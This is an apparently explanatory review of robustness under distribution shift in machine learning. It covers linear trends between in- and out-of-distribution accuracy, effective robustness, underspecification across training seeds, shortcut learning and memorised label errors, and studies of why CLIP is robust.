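Predicting the fourth model's accuracy from the line requires the first three models' accuracies on the new data, which Recht and colleagues could measure only by collecting and labelling 10,000 new images. Until someone labels data from the new setting, nobody knows the line's slope or height, so it can't be used to predict the first model's accuracy there. A developer who still has the labelled images doesn't need a prediction, because testing the fourth model on them is easy and more reliable.

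The line is more useful when the labelled data belong to someone else, such as a hospital that reports scores but can't release its records. It also helps with planning, since a model of the usual kind would need about 89% accuracy on the original ImageNet images to reach 80% on the new ones. Researchers later found a way to estimate some of these lines without labels, from how often two models give the same prediction.

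### Effective robustness

The line also changes what counts as a robust model. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate in both settings, but it loses nearly three times as much. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted data) − β(accuracy on the original data),

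where β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with original accuracy x. In the forecast above, PNASNet has an effective robustness of 72.2 − 72.4 = −0.2 points, so it is about as robust as its accuracy would suggest.

By this measure, most methods designed to make models robust did almost nothing on the re-collected images. Across models, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set also had little correlation with effective robustness to synthetic shifts, only 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial examples. The main exception among the methods was training on much more data, but its gains were small and uneven. Noisy Student, the network that outscored people on altered photographs, was only 1.1 points above the line, and another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. These figures are for models from 2020,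 before CLIP, which is much further above the line.

The results were better on the test set of ImageNet renditions, where one combination of image augmentations gave 11.2 points of effective robustness without any extra training photographs. Renditions are a natural shift, so the finding that augmentation doesn't help with natural shifts has at least one exception.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. In a test of whether networks stay correct across nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line. But this training had lowered their original accuracy so much that they scored 8.5 points lower on the hardest frames than the same networks without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data, and a useful method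 has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

The measure also depends on which test set counts as the original. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images. Switching the baseline from ImageNet's test set to YFCC's reversed the conclusion about which models were more robust. The paper proposes controlling for accuracy on both test sets. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models, removing the effect of in-domain performance before comparing a model's results on different new test sets.

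### Why the points might fall on a line

Older theory gives no reason to expect a line. It usually shows that a model's accuracy can differ between two distributions by at most some measure of the distance between them. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data could score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the new data.

Recht and colleagues showed that a line follows if images differ only in difficulty and models only in skill. They assume that a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), and that the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v. The model's rescaled accuracy is then (s − m)/√(v² + 1). This is linear in s, so models' rescaled accuracies on two such test sets are linearly related. Harder images in the new test set lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty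 flattens it. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, derives a line from the simpler assumption that both test sets mix the same easy and hard images in different proportions.

These accounts assume that the same images are hard for all the models. Mania and Sra (2020) tested this in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* For each pair among 66 ImageNet models, they measured the share of images that the less accurate model classified correctly and the more accurate one did not. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of them. To a good approximation, the more accurate model correctly classifies every image that the less accurate one does, plus others.

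This isn't enough by itself. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test set, and each gets right every image that the previous one does. The images that the second model gets right and the first gets wrong make up 10% of that test set. If they make up 40% of the new one, and the new one has no images that only the third model gets right, the scores could become 50%, 90% and 90%, which is far from a line. Mania and Sra therefore also require that the share of any such group not change too much in the new data. Between the two ImageNet test sets, no share fell by more than about 31% or rose by more than about 38%, apart from a small allowance for rare groups.

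When both conditions hold and three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one must fall within 5.5 percentage points of the line through the other two. If the models made their mistakes independently, a shift of the same size could put it 16 percentage points from that line. Shared mistakes therefore explain why models fall near a line, but real models fall much nearer to it than the guarantee requires. Nobody can check the second condition in advance, because measuring the shares requires labelled data from the new setting.

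Miller and colleagues derived a line from the geometry of the data instead. In their model, each of two equally common classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier chooses a class by the sign of θ·x, where the weights θ have length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its rescaled accuracy is θ·μ/σ. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. The rescaled accuracy becomes

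(α/γ)(θ·μ/σ) + (β/(γσ))(θ·Δ).

The first term is the old rescaled accuracy multiplied by α/γ, a factor that is the same for every classifier. If α/γ is 0.7, an accuracy of 90% falls to 81.5%, and one of 97.5% falls to 91.5%. The second term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ.

The derivation assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knew θ could choose Δ to point against it, and the line would disappear. The derivation also assumes that the spread of the data keeps its shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes that shape because, unlike a photograph, it is as strong in fine detail as in coarse patterns. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images. The r² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good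 evidence that the model is at least partly right. But the model predicts that a classifier with 50% accuracy stays at 50%, while on the ImageNet line above it drops to 38%.

### More than one line

Pre-training can violate the requirement that the classifier be independent of the shift, because the extra data may contain information about the new setting. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on wildlife photographs followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs. On satellite images and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, pre-trained networks were more accurate but stayed on the ordinary line. This may be because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with wildlife cameras in new positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above, though Miller and colleagues didn't test this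 explanation. A line fitted to one kind of model therefore may not hold for the other.

Networks trained on ImageNet, with no CIFAR-10 training, also did worse on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, but their accuracy fell less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning patterns particular to the CIFAR-10 training set, and part from new images that are harder for current models, though people do about equally well on both test sets.

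Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) found much less regularity in the largest of these comparisons, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine kinds of network pre-trained on ImageNet, trained them further on other image tasks to produce more than 31,000 networks, and compared ID and OOD accuracy for 172 pairs of datasets. For some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line. For others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different OOD accuracies. In some pairs every network did badly on the new data whatever its ID accuracy, and in others there was no clear pattern.

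Wenzel and colleagues' results differ from those of earlier studies partly because of the choice of datasets. Much of the evidence for tight lines came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and close variants of their test sets. Wenzel and colleagues also found an almost perfect line on the ImageNet shifts, but the pattern didn't hold across their wider range of tasks.

In these experiments, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy never fell systematically as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose, so it was still reasonable to choose the model with the best ID score. On average, ID accuracy also predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure available from the original data, and adding accuracy on artificially corrupted images improved the prediction only slightly. Accuracy on labelled data from other new settings was the best predictor overall.

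## Models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere

Choosing the model with the best ID score doesn't help when all the candidates score about the same, which is common. Training involves random choices, and repeating it with a different random seed (the number that fixes those choices) usually produces a model with almost the same ID accuracy, but its OOD accuracy can be very different.

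### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed this with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. They further trained 100 copies of it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

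On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

A model can do well on MNLI by answering "implies" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the models on HANS, which includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all five types of pair for which the shortcut fails, it ranged from 5% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%.

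Even the best run was only slightly better than guessing. On passive sentences, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "The student stopped the doctor", no run scored above 4%. The seed affected how heavily a model relied on the shortcut, but no model reliably learned the grammar.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the better and worse runs on HANS lie in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

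Small differences in ID score also poorly predict which run will do better, even on more ID data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of BERT on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Runs of a larger version of BERT differed more, and their validation scores predicted test scores better.

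### Why the training loss can't choose

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good in-distribution accuracy. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

A linear classifier with two features shows how this happens. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that in the training data both features, x₁ and x₂, always equal y. The classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)y on these data. The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so weights (w₁, w₂) of (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2) all give the same loss and 100% accuracy.

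Suppose that when the classifier is in use, x₁ still equals the label but x₂ has the opposite sign. The score becomes (w₁ − w₂)y, so the classifier is always right if w₁ is larger and always wrong if w₂ is larger. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the loss depends on it. Here the loss depends equally on both weights, so they change by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) will be 100% accurate in the new setting, and one that starts at (−0.1, 0.1) will be 0% accurate. More data from the same source won't help, because the two features agree in every new example. Training can favour x₁ only if the data include examples where the features disagree.

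D'Amour and colleagues found a similar situation in genetics, where many variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another. They built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people outside the mainly British training population. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

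Underspecification doesn't cause every shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors make around suspicious lesions. The marks can reflect things the doctor knows that the photograph doesn't otherwise show, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use them, and every training run that scores well will share the defect. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the defect can score just as well, but training may not find it.

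### Stress tests on image and medical models

To detect underspecification, D’Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only small details such as the random seed, and checked that the in-distribution scores were nearly equal. They then gave the models stress tests, which check for behaviour that an ordinary test can miss. A stress test may score groups of examples separately, use data from a shifted distribution, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

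The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The corruptions are at their most severe level, and ObjectNet is the set of objects photographed in varied scenes.

| Test set (accuracy, %) | ResNet-50 | BiT |
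|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Within each group, ImageNet accuracy did not clearly correlate with accuracy on any of the corruptions.

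But the two kinds of network differ much more from each other than seeds do. BiT's average accuracy is 36 points higher than ResNet-50's on pixelated images and 26 points higher on ObjectNet. BiT has higher ID accuracy than ResNet-50 and also does better on every test in the table, even though ID accuracy can't be used to predict which of two ResNet-50s will do better. ID and OOD accuracy can therefore follow a line across many kinds of model even when there is underspecification within each kind.

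The medical results show the same pattern, but less conclusively. Ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also had nearly identical calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match true rates of disease) on all four familiar cameras, but markedly different calibration on the new one.

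D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions. On one skin type, accuracy varied between versions more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03). But they tested four skin types, and the probability of at least one result this strong by chance is about 11%. They call the analysis exploratory.

### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

In the two-feature example, nothing in training pushed the model towards one feature over the other. But if a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real signal does, training pushes the model towards the shortcut.

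Suppose a model sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and land birds. The bird's shape indicates the correct class in 90% of both the training photographs and the new ones. The background indicates the correct class in 95% of the training photographs but only 20% of the new ones. A model that uses the background for a random fraction s of photographs, and shape for the rest, has an ID accuracy of 90 + 5s percent and an OOD accuracy of 90 − 70s percent. Among these models, OOD accuracy falls 14 points for each point that ID accuracy rises, so the model with the highest ID accuracy has the lowest OOD accuracy.

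Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose across models in their 172 pairs of datasets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies missed such trends because they compared too narrow a range of models. They tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals in which a model must detect tumours. They took ten networks trained with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. As the number of passes changed, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions in nearly every network, though the changes in ID accuracy were small.

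The trend disappeared on a graph of all ten networks that included only the versions with ten passes. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies but widely different OOD accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. Differences between the networks had hidden the trend within each one.

To get a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy at first, then fell as ID accuracy rose further. Using ordinary training methods, they also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which works much like the example above. On Waterbirds, stopping training at the highest ID accuracy meant missing the highest OOD accuracy. Researchers who always choose models by ID accuracy would therefore miss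 the models that contradict the line.

### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a clue to the label. They corrupted each training label with probability 50%. Among networks that reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The two rose together when there were no wrong labels, and also, though less closely, when the networks had not memorised all the errors, for example because the researchers stopped training early.

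To fit a wrong label, a network has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, because the features that predict the right label can't fit the wrong one. Suppose a classifier gives a positive example a score of +1.5, and memorising wrong labels has left it with a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 nuisance features. In the original data, these features vary at random and their effects mostly cancel. If a shift moves each of them by 0.4 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2, to −0.5, and the classifier gets the example wrong.

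More training data can lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a task with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features. When some labels were wrong, larger training sets raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more of the nuisance features to fit the additional wrong labels. When all the labels were right, both accuracies rose.

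The effect depends on the direction of the shift. In the simulation, the relationship was inverse when the shift was within 45° of the most harmful direction, and became more positive at wider angles. A random direction is almost certain to be close to 90° from the most harmful one, as in Miller and colleagues' explanation of the line. Memorised errors are therefore most dangerous when the shift is related to what the model learned, as when a shortcut stops working. In the image experiments, wrong labels reversed the relationship only when the data also contained a shortcut.

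### Whether benchmarks hide the problem

If shortcuts often do harm, methods designed to remove them should beat ordinary training on out-of-distribution benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the state of the art on all of them. This could mean that shortcuts rarely matter in practice.

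Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading benchmarks can't test whether a method removes shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that under these conditions there should not be a strong positive linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks do show such a relationship. They recommend looking for events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

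A benchmark's average can also hide harmful shifts within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, took hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. They then searched for the subset of those examples on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with ID accuracy. They chose the subset using one group of models and tested it on another, so that chance patterns in the first group would not count.

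For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total). The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up about 47% of the toxic comments and 25% of the wildlife photographs, but only 6% of PACS, a set of images of objects in different artistic styles. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was only weak on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult images alone don't explain the result.

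The correlation can be negative on three-quarters of the patients and still be positive overall. Suppose model B has higher ID accuracy than model A. On 77% of the patients, A is 70% accurate and B is 68% accurate. On the rest, A is 50% accurate and B is 70% accurate. B's overall accuracy is then 68.5% and A's is 65.4%, even though B is worse for most patients.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers used the correct labels to choose subsets with a negative correlation. Such a subset matters more if its members have something in common that a doctor or developer could recognise. The wildlife subset seems to, since it contains more partly hidden animals and infrared pictures. The X-ray subset is less distinctive, since one category of lung-lining conditions appears in 68% of its images, compared with 61% of the full set. In an earlier version of the abstract, Salaudeen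 and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, but they changed this to "can be" in the published version.

There is still a good case for relying on the line. In Wenzel and colleagues' study, ID accuracy was the best predictor available from the original data. The clearest exceptions come from unusual conditions, including heavily corrupted labels, classifiers trained to differ from one another, and subsets chosen for their results. A hospital that must use one model for everyone would choose B if it cared only about overall accuracy. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether B is safe for each group of patients or has avoided shortcuts.

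### Telling the cases apart beforehand

A developer can look for underspecification by training several copies of a model and comparing their answers on unlabelled data from the new setting. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the categories that ObjectNet covers, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. Much more disagreement than usual is a sign that the original data fit more than one way of classifying the new inputs. But agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, since the 100 BERT models agreed almost perfectly on the passive sentences and nearly all their answers were wrong.

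To find a shortcut that all the copies share, the developer can look for training examples that contradict it, such as a waterbird photographed on land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to find these examples without labelling the backgrounds. A trained network classifies most examples by the shortcut but memorises each exception, so a fixed change to the input flips its answer far more often on the exceptions. Giving these examples more influence in training raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups were known. The method can't help if the training data contain no exceptions, as in the two-feature example.

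A few exceptions are also an unreliable basis for choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores averaged over groups greatly overestimated test performance and sometimes led the researchers to choose worse settings. Some groups had as few as two validation examples. A model that is right about such examples 30% of the time will get both right 9% of the time, so a developer who tries 50 settings could expect four or five to look perfect on that group by luck.

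Memorised label errors are easier to check for. If experts recheck a sample of the training labels and find 10% of them wrong, a model that reproduces every training label must have memorised the errors. The developer can then correct the labels or stop training earlier.

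## Models trained on web-scale data: how much robustness, and why

Most of the models described so far learned to classify from a single labelled dataset, such as ImageNet or the X-rays of one or two hospitals. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a family of models trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. On several natural shifts where ordinary ImageNet models lose much of their accuracy, CLIP loses far less, so it is the main counterexample to the folklore. Researchers still disagree about whether CLIP is better at handling unfamiliar images or was simply trained on more kinds of image.

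### How CLIP learns and classifies

An ordinary ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 fixed categories and learns from photographs that people had to label. CLIP learns from pictures and the text people had already posted with them. In training, it must pick which of 32,768 randomly sampled pieces of text accompanied a given image, according to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*.

CLIP uses one network to turn the image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each text. A score sᵢ measures how similar text i's list is to the image's, and the model gives that text the probability exp(sᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/T), where a smaller T puts more of the probability on the highest-scoring text. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the true caption, which also lowers the scores of the wrong ones. Researchers call this contrastive training.

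After training, CLIP can classify images without labelled examples of the new task. This is called zero-shot classification. To sort cats from dogs, a developer writes the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that better matches each image. If the scores are 0.25 for cat and 0.30 for dog, and the temperature T is 0.01, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. With 1,000 such texts, one per category, a developer can test CLIP on ImageNet even though it never trained on ImageNet's labels.

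### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

OpenAI's researchers compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet.

| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs re-collected by the original procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 categories | 37.7 | 88.9 |
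| ObjectNet | Objects photographed against varied backgrounds, at varied angles | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The line fitted earlier to three ordinary models predicts about 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scores almost 6 points above its prediction, compared with 1.1 points for Noisy Student.

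Two of the larger gaps, on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, need careful interpretation. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a close relative like ResNet-101 was almost bound to fail on them. ImageNet-R has only 200 categories, which makes it easier to pick the right one, so CLIP's 88.9% doesn't mean that it recognises drawings better than photographs. Neither problem affects CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches, which cover all 1,000 categories. CLIP also leads by 40 points on ObjectNet, though that comparison covers only the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

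*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave earlier signs that broad pre-training would help. It compared older language-processing methods with BERT and similar models. On a task that involved rating how alike two sentences are, an older network's score fell by more than 35% when the sentences came from a different source than its training data. The score of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pre-training data, rose slightly. The drop was no smaller for larger versions of BERT than for smaller ones. The amount of text can't fully explain the results either, since some of the older methods used word representations trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while BERT was trained on about 3 billion.

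In a comparison of image models by Wiles and colleagues, pre-training helped under many kinds of distribution shift, while most other remedies helped mainly in particular settings (cited in Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*).

### What training on ImageNet does to CLIP

OpenAI suggested that ordinary networks do badly on other datasets partly because they have trained on ImageNet, like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. To test this, its researchers kept CLIP's internal representation of images and fitted a linear classifier to it using ImageNet's labelled training photographs.

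Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet's training images raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, which was built to closely match ImageNet, but it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Much of what the classifier learned was therefore useful only on photographs collected the way ImageNet's were. A developer who chose between the two versions by ImageNet accuracy would pick the one that is less accurate on those four datasets.

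Classifiers fitted to only a few photographs per category kept some of CLIP's extra robustness and lost more of it as the number of photographs grew. With 16 per category, the classifier was as accurate on ImageNet as zero-shot CLIP but less robust.

### Five candidate causes

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, where the images come from, the captions, the text prompts used for classification, and contrastive training.

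Earlier work had ruled out training-set size as the explanation for the extra robustness. When a model is trained on less of the same data, its accuracy on data like the training data and its accuracy on unlike data change together, following the same linear trend as other models.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They used CLIP's method to train one network on the photographs and captions, and trained another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. On most shifts the two kinds of network followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network with OpenAI's trained text network improved its accuracy but not its effective robustness, which is its accuracy above that line.

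They also ran more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some of which surrounded the category name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Suppose a network is exactly on the line, with 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.4% on ImageNet-V2. If it guesses at random on half the images, its scores fall to about 38.1% and 32.2%. The line predicts only 27.6% for a model at 38.1%, so guessing has added 4.6 points of effective robustness while halving the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

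Contrastive training didn't explain the robustness either. Networks trained on ImageNet's images using several contrastive methods but no captions had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation was the source of the images. Fang and colleagues tested it using YFCC, the Flickr collection, because CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet networks. They trained a network on about 15 million of its images without the captions. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, used the matches to label 1.7 million of the images, and trained the network further as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so most of the robustness remained without a language model.

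This is good evidence that captions help mainly by letting developers collect varied images without paying people to label them. It is weaker evidence that diversity itself is the cause, as Fang and colleagues describe it, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and no experiment changed only the diversity of the images.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) put more weight on captions. Of more than 200 models, only three scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. All three (CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC) were trained on at least 400 million captioned images. SEER, trained on a billion images without captions, kept only 68% of its ImageNet accuracy.

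But a survey of finished models can't separate causes that occur together. A model that has never trained on text can't match images to category names, so SEER's developers had to train it on labelled examples to make it an ImageNet classifier. Such training alone removed most of CLIP's effective robustness, so it could explain SEER's result even if captions have no direct effect.

### Whether the test sets are new to CLIP

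ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch were designed to look unlike ImageNet, but the web is full of drawings, so CLIP may have trained on very similar pictures, or even on the test images.

OpenAI's researchers looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They found no overlap with ObjectNet. This rules out exact copies as the main explanation for CLIP's robustness, but not pictures that closely resemble the test images.

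OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outside researchers study models trained the same way on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch pictures in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The LAION-trained model's accuracy rose with similarity to the training images, from 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION to as much as 69% on sketches with a duplicate there.

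That pattern alone doesn't prove that similar training images help, because a sketch unlike anything on the web may also be harder to recognise. So the researchers retrained CLIP after removing images from its training data, LAION. For each test picture, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test picture than that one. The test pictures were then no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's.

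Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so training images that closely resemble the test images are not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

Deleting the closest matches to a set of sketches still leaves other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how many. The researchers hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test-set images. They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture, like a photograph, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting them strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to each group belonged there.

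With these strict settings, they found about 16 million renditions in a deduplicated version of LAION. The 2023 experiment had removed pictures similar to the test images, but about 12 million of these renditions remained.

The researchers therefore built a training set of 57 million images that the classifier had labeled natural. A CLIP model trained on it did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

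For drawings and other renditions, this conclusion seems mostly right. ImageNet Sketch is strictly out of distribution for CLIP, since a different process produced it. But the shift is closer to a subpopulation shift, in which a style that makes up at least 8% of the training images makes up nearly all of the test images. CLIP's score on ImageNet Sketch therefore doesn't measure how it would handle a style absent from its training data.

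"Illusion" is too strong a word for CLIP in general. ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 consist of photographs, so drawings in the training data can't directly explain CLIP's advantage on them. The same paper also reports that models trained on one style generalise somewhat to the other. Someone who needs a model to recognise sketches still benefits from CLIP's accuracy, whatever its cause.

The cause matters more for forecasting. If CLIP does well because its training data cover so much, it should do worse on images that are rare on the web. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 99.75% for people, even though CLIP reads other kinds of text in images well. OpenAI attributes the gap to poor generalisation to images that the training data don't cover.

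CLIP is also less robust to synthetic shifts, such as noise, blur and artificial stylisation, than to natural ones. Feuer and colleagues found that a large CLIP model kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts but only 68% on synthetic ones, where Noisy Student kept 82%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly reports that CLIP is generally no more robust than comparable standard models except on natural shifts. This may be because heavily corrupted photographs are uncommon on the web, but neither study tested that explanation.

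### What pre-training can and can't fix

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 pre-trained models that other developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, including one pre-trained on 2 billion captioned images. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none had more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2.

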